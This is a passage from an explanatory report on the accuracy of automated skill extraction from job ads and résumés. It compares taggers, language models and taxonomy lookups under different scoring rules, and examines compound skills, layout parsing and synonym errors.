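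Finding the right entry is hard for people too. Three annotators independently linked the test spans to ESCO, with an agreement of 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. They found no suitable entry for 18% of the spans. A matching tool that compares only ESCO entries would lose those requirements even if it made no mistakes.

The team also had six hiring consultants review 230 skills that the system had extracted from 23 ads. The consultants judged 73% to be essential requirements, 17% to be optional, and 10% to be unclear or irrelevant. So about 90% of what the system returned was a real skill for the job, which is much higher than 56%. The 90% may be generous, because the consultants belong to a recruitment service that operates under Kariyer.net, and judging whether a listed skill seems reasonable is easier than listing the skills from scratch. Still, the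 two figures are compatible, since the system seems to return mostly sensible skills but miss many others.

Surprisingly, the system missed Power BI, a data program, in an ad for a marketing and reporting job, and the Logo program in a finance ad. The consultants considered both essential. A plain word search would have found either one if it had been on the list of search terms.

In *Automated Extraction and Classification of IT Job Market Data*, a Romanian project, Vilcea, Cotfas and colleagues (2026) ran open language models on their own machines to process 56,062 ads. The software kept 2,152 of them, extracted 2,797 distinct skills and mapped these to 881 ESCO entries. They conclude that local models can effectively replace cloud services for this kind of work, but their abstract gives no accuracy score or human check. It supports the conclusion with counts, which could be just as high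 if the system had extracted the wrong skills.

### Where exact match misleads

The last requirement in the ad that Dana answered is "Good communication skills essential". The SkillSpan guidelines leave out words of degree, so the correct span is "communication skills". Under exact match, an extractor that returned "Good communication skills" would score zero for this requirement, though the extra word wouldn't affect a matching tool. An extractor that returned only "skills" would also score zero, but deservedly, because it wouldn't identify which skill the ad requires.

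Relaxed match accepts both, which is why it raises scores so much. Using their best prompt with GPT-3.5, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.31 with exact match and 0.58 with relaxed match. The gap was larger in the Turkish results, where GPT-4o without examples had an exact score of 0.15 and a partial score of 0.79, five points below the BERT tagger's 0.84. GPT-4o found most of the skills, but its boundaries often differed from those in the reference labels.

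Definitions of "relaxed" matching also differ. Nguyen and colleagues accept any overlap between the two spans, while the Chinese benchmark requires the overlap to make up at least half of the text that the two spans cover together.

Exact match probably understates how useful language models are for hiring. The best evidence is from the Turkish tests, where BERT scored higher than Claude on exact match, but Claude scored much higher on the test closest to what a matching tool needs. Relaxed match overstates their usefulness, as the example of the bare word "skills" shows. Scoring the final ESCO entry avoids both problems but has a smaller one, which is that near misses get no credit. In the Turkish tests, for example, the system mapped "to report" to "write situation reports" where the annotators had chosen "write work-related reports". Of 120 linking errors that the team examined, 14 were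 near misses of this kind, so giving credit for them would raise the score only a little.

Some tasks classify a whole ad instead of extracting phrases from it. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) compared a prompted language model with a trained BERT classifier at judging whether ads for machine-learning engineers implied a need for communication or collaboration. It used macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts equally. The language model scored 0.86 on both skills, while BERT scored 0.77 on communication and 0.64 on collaboration. BERT answered "yes" to nearly everything and correctly rejected only one of the four ads that didn't call for collaboration. Four ads are a small sample for a comparison, and the researchers tested only ads on which their two annotators agreed, which removes the hard cases. Even so, the result fits the Turkish one,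 in that prompted models do relatively better when scores depend more on meaning than on exact phrase boundaries.

### What newer models might change

The newest models named in these span tests, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. Vendors in December 2026 can use much newer models, so 0.57 should not be taken as the limit of what a language model can do.

Newer models should miss fewer implied skills, since finding those depends on general ability. Exact-match scores may rise more slowly because they also depend on each team's annotation rules, such as excluding job titles or splitting every list into separate skills, and a model has to be shown those rules. The Turkish tests support this. With ten tailored examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.20 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.35, while Claude's score more than doubled once it had examples of the annotators' habits.

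Beyond some point, a higher score is also no longer evidence of a better extractor. Two trained annotators labelled the same 100 samples from the Chinese benchmark, and their exact-match F1 with each other was only 0.53. One marked about 1.7 times as many spans as the other. GPT-4o scored 0.67 on the benchmark and Claude 0.63, so both models agreed with the official labels more than the annotators agreed with each other.

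This doesn't mean the models judge skills better than people do. Four language models drafted the labels and human annotators corrected them, so the final labels may well retain some of the models' choices about which phrases to mark and where each one starts and ends. A fairer test would have people label the ads without seeing a draft, and report how well a second person scores against the first under the same scoring rule. An employer could run this test on a few dozen of its own ads with a current model, and would learn more from it than from any published average.

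## How accurate are skill extractors on résumés?

In the few studies that have tested them on real résumés, trained taggers got at best about half of the hard skills and job titles exactly right. Their exact-match F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, depending on the language and sample, while word lists and semantic matching stayed below 0.23. One large language model reached 0.72 on soft skills, but under a different scoring rule, so this doesn't show that it beats the taggers. All these scores measure only extraction accuracy.

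### Why researchers mostly test on job ads

Anyone can collect job ads from the web, but résumés are personal data. Even without a name, a list of employers and dates is often enough to identify someone. The largest comparison so far is *Skill Extraction from Resumes and Job Offers across Six Languages* (2026), by Vásquez-Rodríguez, Audrin and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and its partners. They considered releasing their résumés under pseudonyms but decided against it because the documents held too much sensitive information. Privacy also limits which software researchers can test. In 2024 the same group left out GPT-3.5 because using it would have meant sending applicants' data to an outside company.

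Some résumés are public, but the people who post them online are unusual, and may well write them differently from people who only send them to employers. A team at the Technical University of Munich, whose results come later in this section, used a corpus of 19,465 CVs that other researchers had put on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2020, and added CVs found through Google.

Résumés have no shared benchmark like SkillSpan, which researchers have used to compare many systems on job ads. Most groups therefore test on private samples, and nobody else can rerun their tests.

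### How a résumé differs from an ad

In the six-language collection, annotators marked about 24 hard skills in the average résumé and 8 in the average ad. The skills marked in résumés were also shorter in every language except German. In English they averaged 20 characters, against 38 in ads.

Ads are also worded more consistently than résumés, since an organisation tends to reuse the same template. Résumés consist mostly of fragments and bullet points, and each applicant phrases the same skill in their own way. The same words can count as a skill in one document but not in the other. Vásquez-Rodríguez, Audrin and colleagues, in *Hardware-effective Approaches for Skill Extraction in Job Offers and Resumes* (2024), give the example of an ad that describes a company as specialising in marketing and PR. In a résumé, the same phrase would describe the applicant.

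Recruiters read a résumé against a particular job, but annotators usually see only the résumé and have to decide what counts as a skill without knowing the job. Résumé conventions also vary by country and profession. For example, software developers tend to list projects and programming languages, while HR managers describe responsibilities and results.

### The six-language test

The 2026 study covers English, French, German, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Arca24, which sells HR software in Europe, supplied 100 résumés and 100 job ads in each language, 1,200 documents in all, from about 45 fields of work. Four annotators experienced in the task marked seven kinds of information, and the team scored two of them, hard skills and occupations.

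Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared a rule-based lookup, semantic matching and a supervised tagger, a multilingual version of BERT that learned from the labelled documents.

The rule-based and semantic systems each ran with two lists. Arca24's own list had 10,379 entries that staff collected from real résumés and ads. The ESCO list had 131,623 terms in English and similar numbers in the other languages. The team left out conversational language models because their output varies and is hard to trace, so the study doesn't measure how well current ones find hard skills in résumés.

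The table gives overall F1 for skills and occupations together. The second column shows whichever list-based system did best in that language.

| Language | Best list-based system, résumés (exact) | Supervised model, résumés (exact) | Supervised model, résumés (partial) | Supervised model, ads (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.070 | 0.491 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Italian | 0.197 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.235 |
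| English | 0.171 | 0.385 | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| German | 0.226 | 0.315 | 0.468 | 0.367 |
| Spanish | 0.128 | 0.301 | 0.411 | 0.378 |
| French | 0.093 | 0.269 | 0.434 | 0.464 |

The supervised model scored highest in every language. Its lead was smallest in German and largest in Portuguese, where it scored seven times as high as the best list-based system.

Both the rule-based and the semantic system scored higher with Arca24's list than with ESCO in all six languages, although ESCO supplied about twelve times as many terms. The team attributes this to ESCO's formal wording, which applicants rarely use. Much of the advantage came from job titles, though. On hard skills alone, the rule-based system scored the same with either list in English, and slightly higher with ESCO in French and German.

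Occupations were mostly easier to extract than skills. The supervised model scored higher on occupations in all six sets of résumés, although the difference in English was tiny (0.400 against 0.382). Matching against a good list can be enough for job titles. Semantic matching against Arca24's list scored 0.613 on occupations in German résumés, compared with 0.459 for the supervised model, and the two tied in Italian.

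The ranking of the languages is less reliable than the ranking of the systems. The team kept 10% of the text for testing, which is roughly ten résumés per language and includes about 27 examples of Spanish occupations. Different people also labelled different languages, and they marked spans differently. Skills averaged 54 characters in the Italian ads and 20 in the German ads, and the team attributes the poor score on the Italian ads to their long spans. It could measure agreement between annotators only in English, and it doesn't report the figure. A French applicant's skills may therefore be no harder to extract than a Portuguese applicant's.

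Arca24 has since built the project's algorithms into its software, so algorithms with scores in this range are now part of a real product. The researchers argue that a tool needn't find every skill, because many are redundant and a representative sample gives a recruiter a clear enough picture. That is reasonable if the recruiter then reads the résumé, but much less so if the software sorts or filters applications by the number of matched skills, as it did with Dana's.

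### Are résumés harder than ads?

The paper draws a conclusion about how accuracy on résumés compares with accuracy on job ads, but its results don't settle the question. The supervised model's exact F1, averaged over the six languages, was 0.36 on résumés and 0.35 on ads. Its partial-match F1 was 0.50 on résumés and 0.52 on ads. Résumés scored higher in English, Italian and Portuguese, and ads scored higher in the other three languages.

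The claim rests largely on a manual review of 360 sentences, 30 for each combination of language and document type. Three evaluators compared the supervised model's output with the reference labels and sorted each skill or job title into a category. The paper reports that 26.6% of these items were correct in English résumés and 45.1% in English ads, and concludes that ads are less complex. There are two problems with this.

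The 45.1% comes from Green, the public collection of British job ads, for which the model had more than 8,600 training sentences. On Arca24's own English ads the share was 15.8%, well below the share for résumés. The share was also higher for résumés than for Arca24's ads in French, Italian and Portuguese. Arca24's résumés and Green's ads differ in labelling rules and amount of training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of document type.

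The percentages also understate how often the model is right. To concentrate on errors, the team reviewed only samples in which the model had made at least one mistake, so the share of correct items across all samples must be higher than 26.6%. This filter removes more samples from collections on which the model does well, which makes comparisons between collections even less reliable.

The review is more useful for showing what goes wrong. In English résumés, the largest group of errors (36.2% of all items) was skills the model missed or extracted only in part. Evaluators attributed another 17.0% of items to mistakes in the human labels, and this share reached 24.1% in Italian and 26.4% in Portuguese. These faulty labels account for part of the gap between these scores and a perfect one. In French résumés, by contrast, 29.5% of items were text unrelated to any skill.

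By contrast, the group's 2024 study suggests that skills are easier to extract from résumés than from job ads. It compared 50 English résumés from Arca24, which two HR specialists labelled together, with the ads in Green. The best model, an ordinary English BERT, had an exact F1 of 0.51 on the résumés and 0.46 on the ads, though the ads scored higher on partial match (0.66 to 0.60). In a review of 120 randomly chosen sentences, about 57% of items were correct in résumés and 44% to 48% in ads.

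In the 2024 results, the best model had a precision and recall of about 0.50 each on hard skills. For a résumé with 40 skills, the average in the later study's English sample, it would return about 40 spans. About 20 would be exactly right, and the rest would be wrong or would start or end in the wrong place. A model five times as large, with extra training on ESCO, did no better, scoring 0.45.

My reading of these results would be too generous to résumés if it ignored the training data.

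The similar scores may make résumés look easier to extract skills from than they are. The six-language collection has about 18,200 annotated items in résumés and 5,600 in ads, so résumés could still need more training data to reach the same accuracy. Most vendors also have far easier access to ads than to résumés. The supervised models in these tests were trained and tested on the same kind of document, so a model trained on ads and then applied to résumés could do considerably worse than any of these scores.

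### What people mark and what software marks

A 2025 study gives some idea of what happens when a model trained on ads reads résumés. In Vásquez-Rodríguez, Audrin and colleagues, in *A Human Perspective to AI-based Candidate Screening*, 41 trained annotators from a graduate course in hospitality marked the skills in 46 of their own class's résumés. Most résumés had two or three readers, which made 116 annotations in all. The team then ran three systems on the same texts and compared the hard skills:

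| Source | Skills per résumé | Typical length of a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 16 | Shorter than people's |
| People (all readers combined) | 31 | About 15 characters |
| Supervised model trained on ads | 37 | Longer than people's |
| Mixtral 8x7B, a language model | 52 | 15 to 35 characters |

The paper's results show that the language model and the supervised model both wrote longer skill descriptions than people did, while the rules wrote very short ones. The abstract is inaccurate about the supervised model, because it says that language models write long, detailed descriptions, other systems write very short ones, and people fall in between.

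In one example, a person wrote "interview experience", Mixtral returned a phrase about conducting face-to-face interviews, and the rules matched nothing. The supervised model sometimes returned fragments that aren't skills, such as "my vision" and "nexus".

The team also used cosine similarity to measure how close each system's list was in meaning to the human list. Mixtral came closest. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, and none reached 0.9. The scores compare whole lists and do not measure accuracy, so a system could score well while missing the one skill that a job requires. The results also come from one prompt, one class of students and a model that is now old.

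Human readers agreed little on which skills a résumé listed. They marked 31 skills per résumé in total, but each reader marked only about 12. If two or three readers had marked the same phrases, removing duplicates would have cut the total by more than half, but it fell by only a fifth, to 24. Some of the differences may be only in wording, with one reader using a shorter phrase than another for the same skill, but exact-match scoring would count those as errors too.

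### Soft skills in technical CVs

The best score for a recent language model on CVs comes from a Munich study that covers only soft skills, *Detecting Soft Skills in ML Engineering Roles CVs* (Azamnouri, Ayad and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 300 English CVs, 100 each from machine-learning engineers, data scientists and software engineers. They prompted Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to return each soft skill as a standard label from a fixed taxonomy, along with the exact phrase that supports it. This method suits CVs because candidates mostly describe their soft skills instead of listing them.

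To check the output, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 randomly chosen CVs and settled disagreements by discussion and fixed rules. Against these labels, the model had a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.72. If those rates hold for all 300 CVs, about 420 of the 1,367 soft skill mentions it extracted were wrong and it missed about 330 others, an average of about 1.4 false and 1.1 missed mentions per CV.

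The true rates are probably somewhat worse. The team compared models and prompts over 22 trials, scoring each on the same 100 CVs, and adjusted the prompt after each trial to avoid the errors it found. The score therefore partly reflects how well the prompt fits those CVs, and the team did not label a fresh set for a final test. It also did not compute an agreement coefficient, such as the kappa reported for SkillSpan, because it considered the task interpretive. Without one, it is unclear whether 0.72 is close to what a second person would score or far below it.

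The trials show how much the set-up matters. A small Gemini model with a simple prompt had a precision of 0.32, meaning about two out of three extracted skills were wrong. Precision was still only 0.35 in the eighth trial, but rose to 0.63 by the twelfth, after the team had switched to a larger model and added rules that required evidence in the text. The trials can't separate the effects of these two changes. Two employers who say they use "Gemini" to read résumés could therefore get very different results.

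The 0.72 can't be compared with the taggers' 0.385. Azamnouri and colleagues chose from a limited list of soft skills, while the six-language study scored taggers on where hard skills and job titles begin and end. The two studies also used different CVs and annotators.

### When the file scrambles the text

All these scores assume that the software has read the file properly. Many résumés have two columns, and a program that reads straight across the page will mix them. Suppose Dana's résumé had a narrow column with her software on the left and her work history on the right. The extracted text might then read:

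> MS Excel Reconciled bank statements and
> SPSS processed supplier invoices

Every word is there, but a tagger could easily take "SPSS processed supplier invoices" for a single skill.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs*, found that about 20% of résumés have such layouts. They built a system for the Chinese company Alibaba that works in four steps:

1. It takes the text and its position on the page from the PDF, and uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into characters, for any parts that are images.
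2. A model trained on about 500 résumés finds the blocks on the page, such as a sidebar.
3. The software sorts the blocks, then the lines inside each block, and numbers the lines.
4. A language model picks out employers, dates, job titles and descriptions. For long descriptions it returns only line numbers, and the software copies those lines from the original.

On 100 real résumés, the language model Claude 4 reached an F1 of 0.919 when it worked from plain OCR text and 0.959 inside this system. (The paper calls this a 40-point gain, but it is four points.) The gain was much larger on long text, mainly the descriptions of what people did in each job, where F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.854. On dates, F1 was already 0.986 with plain OCR and fell slightly inside the system. Bello, a widely used commercial parser, scored 0.500 on long text and 0.879 on dates. A recruiter who sees the right dates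 in such a profile may assume that the rest is complete, although applicants like Dana show most of their skills in the descriptions.

The full system also splits the task into parts and uses line numbers, so layout alone doesn't explain the rise from 0.548 to 0.854. In a separate test on artificial résumés, removing only the layout step lowered accuracy on long text from 0.858 to 0.758 but barely changed accuracy on employers, titles and dates. Having the model write out the text itself instead of using line numbers lowered the score by almost eight points.

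Two features of the evaluation probably favour Alibaba's system. The evaluation counts a description as correct only if it is a near-copy of the reference, so a model that tidies the wording can fail even when it keeps every skill. The team also produced the reference labels by running its own layout parser and a language model and then correcting the output by hand, so some of the parser's choices may remain in the labels. Zhu and colleagues did not score skills, so the loss of 10 points on descriptions is only an indirect sign of how many skills would be missed because of a bad reading order.

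Scoring rules for parsing vary as much as those for skills. *JobHop v2* (2026), which extracts career histories from résumés, gives a date 85 points if the year and month match and 60 if only the year does. A date that doesn't match at all still gets 15 points, so the same output averages higher under this rule than it would under exact match.

Newer software has not solved the reading-order problem. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested current models on clean, degraded and real-world documents of many kinds, and scored both the text they recovered and its order. OvisOCR2, one of the stronger models, scored 77.8 out of 100 for text and 66.5 for order. Other models had a similar gap, including Qwen3.5, which scored 73.8 and 60.9. These documents are not résumés, which are often simpler, so the scores are better evidence of the kind of error than of how often it happens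 in hiring.

Some of these errors are not visible in the output. In one document, a parser dropped a label and its 25% weight but kept the labels around it. If a parser dropped one job from a résumé in the same way, the profile would look complete, and a recruiter would have no reason to open the original file.

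## Why are compound skills split apart or run together?

Most skill extractors mark continuous runs of words, so they cannot mark two skills that share a word as two separate runs. In "develop reporting software and statistical software", an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the verb belongs to both skills but appears only once. A word-by-word tagger has to either mark the whole phrase as one span or give the verb to only one of the skills. Language models can avoid this by writing out each skill in full, but they then make other errors. The evidence in this section covers extraction accuracy and, in a few places, how well software links a phrase to a taxonomy.

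### Three outputs for one phrase

An extractor could return any of these:

- one merged span, which is the whole phrase
- two correct skills, "develop reporting software" and "develop statistical software"
- two fragments, "develop reporting software" and "statistical software"

The fragments look almost right, but the second is missing its verb. "Statistical software" would match Dana's résumé because she uses SPSS, even though she has never developed any software.

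The scores depend on whether the annotators marked the phrase as one skill or two. In this table, partial match accepts any shared word.

| Output | Exact F1 if annotators marked one skill | Exact F1 if annotators marked two | Partial F1 in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged span | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Two correct skills | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fragments | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Partial match gives all three outputs a perfect score, so it can't detect the problem. Exact match gives credit only for the reading the annotators chose, which on SkillSpan is usually the merged one. Annotators following Zhang and colleagues' guidelines keep a single span when "and" joins two nouns that act as one object of a verb, as in "Coordinate parties and conferences". An extractor that returned the two correct software skills would score zero for the phrase, although its output would be the most useful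 for matching.

### When splitting is the mistake

"Health and safety" is one field of work, but an extractor that splits it returns "health", which could match a nurse's profile, and "safety", which could match profiles in many fields.

The SkillSpan guidelines have annotators mark "Health & Safety and Audit standards" as one span, but a matching tool would do best with two skills, "health and safety standards" and "audit standards". Splitting at every connector would produce "Health", "Safety" and "Audit standards". A rule that looks only for "and" or "&" can't split the phrase correctly, because the extractor has to know that health and safety belong together. A phrase list can keep them together if it includes the term.

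### Why word tags cannot share a word

A tagger gives each word a single B, I or O tag. To mark both software skills correctly, it would have to use "develop" twice and skip "reporting software and" in the second skill, which plain tags don't allow. The closest it can get is B-I-I-I-I-I, which gives the merged span, or B-I-I-O-B-I, which gives the fragments.

Separate layers of tags solve part of the problem. SkillSpan has one layer for skills and another for knowledge, so a scientific method can be marked inside a longer skill about designing experiments. SkillSpan contains 301 such overlaps. But the two software skills are of the same type, so their tags would conflict in the same layer.

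Another approach adds a special tag for words that several phrases share, and *An Effective Transition-based Model for Discontinuous NER* (2020) reviews tag sets of this kind. "Develop" would get that tag, and a program would then attach it to both objects. If a sentence has two shared verbs, though, the tags alone don't show which object goes with which verb. Most models built for nested phrases don't help either, because they expect one phrase to lie wholly inside the other, and the two software skills overlap only partly.

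*Prompt Engineer* (2025), a study of the skills listed in AI job ads, first tried the SkillSpan model but dropped it because it often returned entire phrases as single skills and was not accurate enough on the study's ads. The study prompted a language model instead, then had to group the output by meaning because the wording varied.

### GPT-3.5 on six collections

The 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues was an early attempt to measure how a language model handles compound skills. In both the list format and the copying format, the team gave GPT-3.5 either no examples or ten labelled ones, five with skills and five without. They chose the examples at random or by similarity to the sentence.

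They also used a syntactic parser to estimate how many of the skills marked by annotators were compound:

| Collection | Share of compound skills |
|---|---|
| SkillSpan | 22.4% |
| Green | 21.9% |
| FIJO | 17.8% |
| Kompetencer | 16.7% |
| Sayfullina | 4.3% |
| Gnehm | 0.02% |

A tagger could therefore score a perfect F1 on SkillSpan even though more than a fifth of the skills it extracts are merged phrases. Gnehm, with its short technology names, has almost no merged phrases.

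Besides career terms (up to 36%) and unrelated text (20%), the errors in the team's sample of 60 wrong answers, ten from each collection, were:

- compound skills (14%)
- spans that were too long (12%)
- other cases, such as bad formatting (about 10%)
- faulty human labels (8%)

A sentence could fall under several types, and 14% of 60 is only about eight sentences. In most of the compound cases, GPT-3.5 had split a phrase that the annotators had kept whole.

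Splitting a compound skill can lose part of it. In one example, annotators marked "Optimize and manage existing reward and benefits programmes and processes" as one skill. In the list format, GPT-3.5 returned "optimize reward and benefits programmes" and "manage reward and benefits processes". It was right to keep "reward and benefits" together, but the two verbs and two objects make four skills. The model paired each verb with only one object, so it left out optimising processes and managing programmes. In the copying format, it marked the same single span as the annotators and got full credit.

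F1 fell as skills grew longer, while the number of skills in a sentence made little difference. Compound skills tend to be long, but the study didn't separate the effect of length from the effect of their parts sharing a word.

GPT-3.5 also returned about 0.3 more skills per sentence than the annotators marked. Splitting can explain only a small part of this excess, though Nguyen and colleagues connect the two. SkillSpan has about 0.3 skills per sentence, so cutting every compound skill in two would add less than 0.07. In the list format the model returned 0.43 extra skills per sentence, so most of them must have been false.

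The paper's claim that the model's spans were one and a half to two words shorter than the annotators' can't be right as stated. In Gnehm, the annotators' spans average only 1.3 words, so the model's can't be that much shorter, yet the paper's appendix gives a difference of more than 3.6. The differences may have been measured in characters.

### What later work found

Nguyen and colleagues expected splitting to help a lot when a later step links skills to a taxonomy, but they didn't test this. The Turkish results fit their view, since Claude scored lower than the tagger on exact spans but led to more correct ESCO entries. However, that study didn't isolate the effect of splitting.

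Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the formatting failures. Herandi and colleagues found one unusable answer in 3,174 validation sentences and none in the test set. They conclude that their method helps particularly with longer or more complex skills, but its gain over older taggers came from the knowledge label, whose spans are mostly short.

Strict output formats can also tie language models to the exact wording of the text, a limit they were supposed to escape. Herandi and colleagues' model has to return each skill verbatim with its neighbouring words, so "develop statistical software" would look like a hallucination if the text didn't contain that exact phrase. Li and colleagues' system tags words, and its checker rejects spans that cross or nest. Nguyen and colleagues' retry prompt told the model to copy the original wording or discard the skill, which would encourage it to replace a correctly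 split skill with a fragment.

### How often taggers merge skills

The six-language study by Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues used the same error types on a newer test. Its reviewers counted a compound-skill error when the tagger had merged two skills into one, while the 2024 cases were mostly splits, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. The reviewers had also filtered out fully correct samples, so the study's percentages overstate how often the errors occur.

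| Language | Merged skills, ads | Merged skills, résumés | Over-long spans, ads | Over-long spans, résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.1% | 1.1% | 16.9% | 3.2% |
| French | 1.6% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Italian | 17.7% | 0.9% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| German | 1.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Portuguese | 8.3% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 2.2% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 7.1% |

Merging was more common in ads than in résumés in every language, likely because applicants often list skills in short fragments, while employers write sentences in which one verb governs several duties. Merging is therefore more likely to distort a job's requirements, which affects every applicant, than a single applicant's profile.

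The Italian figure of 17.7% is less worrying than it looks. The percentages for those ads fit a total of about 62 items, so it would be about 11 merged skills. A tagger trained on the unusually long labels in those ads would also learn to produce long spans.

### Remedies

Nesta, a British innovation charity, has the best-documented attempt to split compound skills by rule. Gallagher, Kerle and colleagues describe how its software for job ads turns "developing visualisations and apps" into "developing visualisations" and "developing apps" by repeating the verb before each object. Some phrases are harder to split. Nesta's *Entity Labelling* gives the example "Working in a team and on an individual basis", whose second half makes no sense without "working".

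According to Nesta's *Model Cards*, a small classifier first predicts whether a span is compound, using only its length and whether it contains "and" or a comma. It can't distinguish "health and safety" from any other phrase of that length with an "and" in it. Its reported accuracy is 94%, but only about 6% of the skills Nesta labelled were compound, so on ordinary ads a classifier that always predicted "single" would do as well.

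The rules then split only 80 of 253 compound spans. Nesta's reviewers judged 66% of the splits good, 9% acceptable and 25% bad, so about 53 of the 253 spans, or roughly one in five, were split well. The software matches each unsplit span to the taxonomy as a whole, which can lose a skill. If it left "use spreadsheet and statistical software" in Dana's ad unsplit, one of the two requirements could be lost.

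Li and colleagues normalised connectors before fine-tuning, rewriting patterns such as "A/B" and "X, Y and Z" into a consistent form. They did not test this step separately.

Showing the model labelled sentences similar to its input should teach it how the annotators treat "and", but the evidence is mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' list format, replacing random examples with similar ones raised exact F1 from 0.29 to 0.34 on FIJO but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.21 on SkillSpan. Similar examples doubled Claude's span score in the Turkish tests. No study has counted how many compound-skill errors they fix.

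A program can reject invalid tag sequences, but this won't catch merged or split skills, because their tag sequences are valid. For *Chinese-SkillSpan*, Li and colleagues added a check of each span's boundaries and its fit with ESCO. This could catch more errors, since a merged phrase will often have no single ESCO entry, but it would still need a way to find the correct split.

**Several taxonomy entries for one phrase.** This remedy avoids the span problem altogether, and Gallagher and colleagues list it as future work for Nesta's tool. Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis*, built a system that ranks every ESCO skill against the whole sentence. For each skill s, it compares every word with the skill and takes a weighted average:

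match = α₁ × cos(word₁, s) + α₂ × cos(word₂, s) + …

The weights α add up to 1, and words closer to the skill get more weight. The software calculates the weights separately for each skill, so a shared word can count towards several skills. It produced three ESCO skills from "Responsible for diagnosing, repairing, and maintaining cars", one each for diagnosing, repairing and maintaining vehicles, and "cars" could count towards all three.

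The synthetic training sentences mostly described one skill each, so the team joined each one to another random sentence to teach the model to handle several topics at once. Without this step, the share of correct skills among the top five fell from 68% to 58% on general ads and from 81% to 77% on technology ads. For sentences with fewer than five correct skills, the share is out of the number that exist. The paper doesn't score compound phrases separately, so these results are only indirect evidence that joining sentences helps with them.

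The method can also return redundant skills, because ESCO has near-duplicates such as "machine learning" and "utilise machine learning". A filter therefore keeps a skill only if it is the best match for at least one word. On the ads used for tuning, this cut the share of redundant labels from 27% to 13% and raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.44. On new ads F1 was about 0.40, but even two of the study's annotators labelling the same ad averaged only 0.44 against each other.

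## Why are synonyms, unstated skills and rare skills missed?

An extractor misses a synonym when the applicant's wording is neither on its list nor close enough in meaning to an entry. It misses an unstated skill because the text never names it. It misses a rare skill because its training data held too few examples or the taxonomy has no entry for it. The studies below measure extraction accuracy, and some also measure how well software links a phrase to the right taxonomy entry, but none measures hiring outcomes.

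### JavaScript, JS and a booking form

Suppose an ad asks for JavaScript, a programming language for interactive web pages, and three applicants know it equally well. One lists "JavaScript", another lists "JS", and the third writes "Built the booking form that customers use on our website".

| Applicant's words | Lookup, list has only "JavaScript" | Lookup, list also has "JS" | Vector matching |
|---|---|---|---|
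| "JavaScript" | Found | Found | Found |
| "JS" | Missed | Found | Found if the encoder's training text linked the two |
| "Built the booking form…" | Missed | Missed | Might return JavaScript, or only something broad such as web programming |

Adding "JS" to the list takes little effort and catches the second applicant, but short forms also cause false matches, since "JS" could be somebody's initials. A program that searches for letters instead of whole words will also find Java, a different language, inside "JavaScript". Nobody can list every variant. Sun points out that job ads often use abbreviations, informal phrases and terms specific to one firm.

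Still, a good skill list helps a lot. In scores that Azamnouri and colleagues collected from earlier work on soft skills in job ads, a dictionary with many variants of each skill reached an F1 of 0.84, against 0.17 for keywords from ESCO. The test conditions may have differed, but the lists probably explain much of the gap.

Vector matching needs no list of variants, but a very short phrase gives an encoder little context. Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues (2024) found in *SKILLMATCH* that a general-purpose encoder was worse at recognising related skills than fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They suspect that training on full sentences makes encoders worse at representing short phrases.

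The third applicant's sentence poses a different problem because it doesn't show whether they know JavaScript. Some people build booking forms with tools that need no code. An extractor that returned JavaScript would be right about this applicant but could be wrong about another who wrote the same thing.

### Wrong synonyms in the taxonomy

ESCO lists synonyms for its skills as "alternative labels". Main and alternative labels together total about 98,000, or roughly seven per skill (De Santo, Malandri and colleagues, 2026, *SkiLLens*). In their 2025 text-encoder study, Decorte and colleagues found that training an encoder on these synonyms made it perform worse on technology ads.

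They scored it with RP@5, short for R-precision at 5, which is the top-five share from the last section written as a formula:

RP@5 = average over all sentences of (correct skills in the top five ÷ the smaller of 5 and R)

Here R is the number of correct skills for the sentence. If a sentence has three correct skills and two of them are in the top five, it scores 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If another has seven correct skills and four are in the top five, it scores 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. The average of the two is 73%. When a sentence has fewer than five correct skills, wrong skills in the remaining places don't lower its score. RP@5 therefore measures how well the skills are ranked, and a hiring tool would still need a rule for where to cut the list off.

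The encoder had already trained on synthetic ad sentences and ESCO's skill descriptions. The team then added a task that taught it to give a skill and its synonyms similar vectors. RP@5 fell from 81.5 to 75.6 on technology ads. On general ads it went from 67.6 to 68.0, which is within the variation between training runs.

Decorte and colleagues found inaccuracies in ESCO's synonyms for technical skills, such as "Live Script" for "JavaScript". JavaScript was originally called LiveScript in 1995, but a separate language now has that name. The researchers think such errors probably caused the drop, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by retraining the encoder on a corrected list.

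The general and technology sets used in this comparison contain only 136 sentences in total, so the 5.9-point drop corresponds to at most about eight sentences. The team also used these sentences for tuning. On the separate test ads, the final encoder, which didn't use the synonyms, scored 64.0 for technology.

A wrong synonym, such as "LiveScript" for JavaScript, probably does more harm in an encoder than in a lookup list. In a list it affects only the few people who write "LiveScript", whereas in an encoder it shifts the vector for JavaScript itself, which is used in every comparison.

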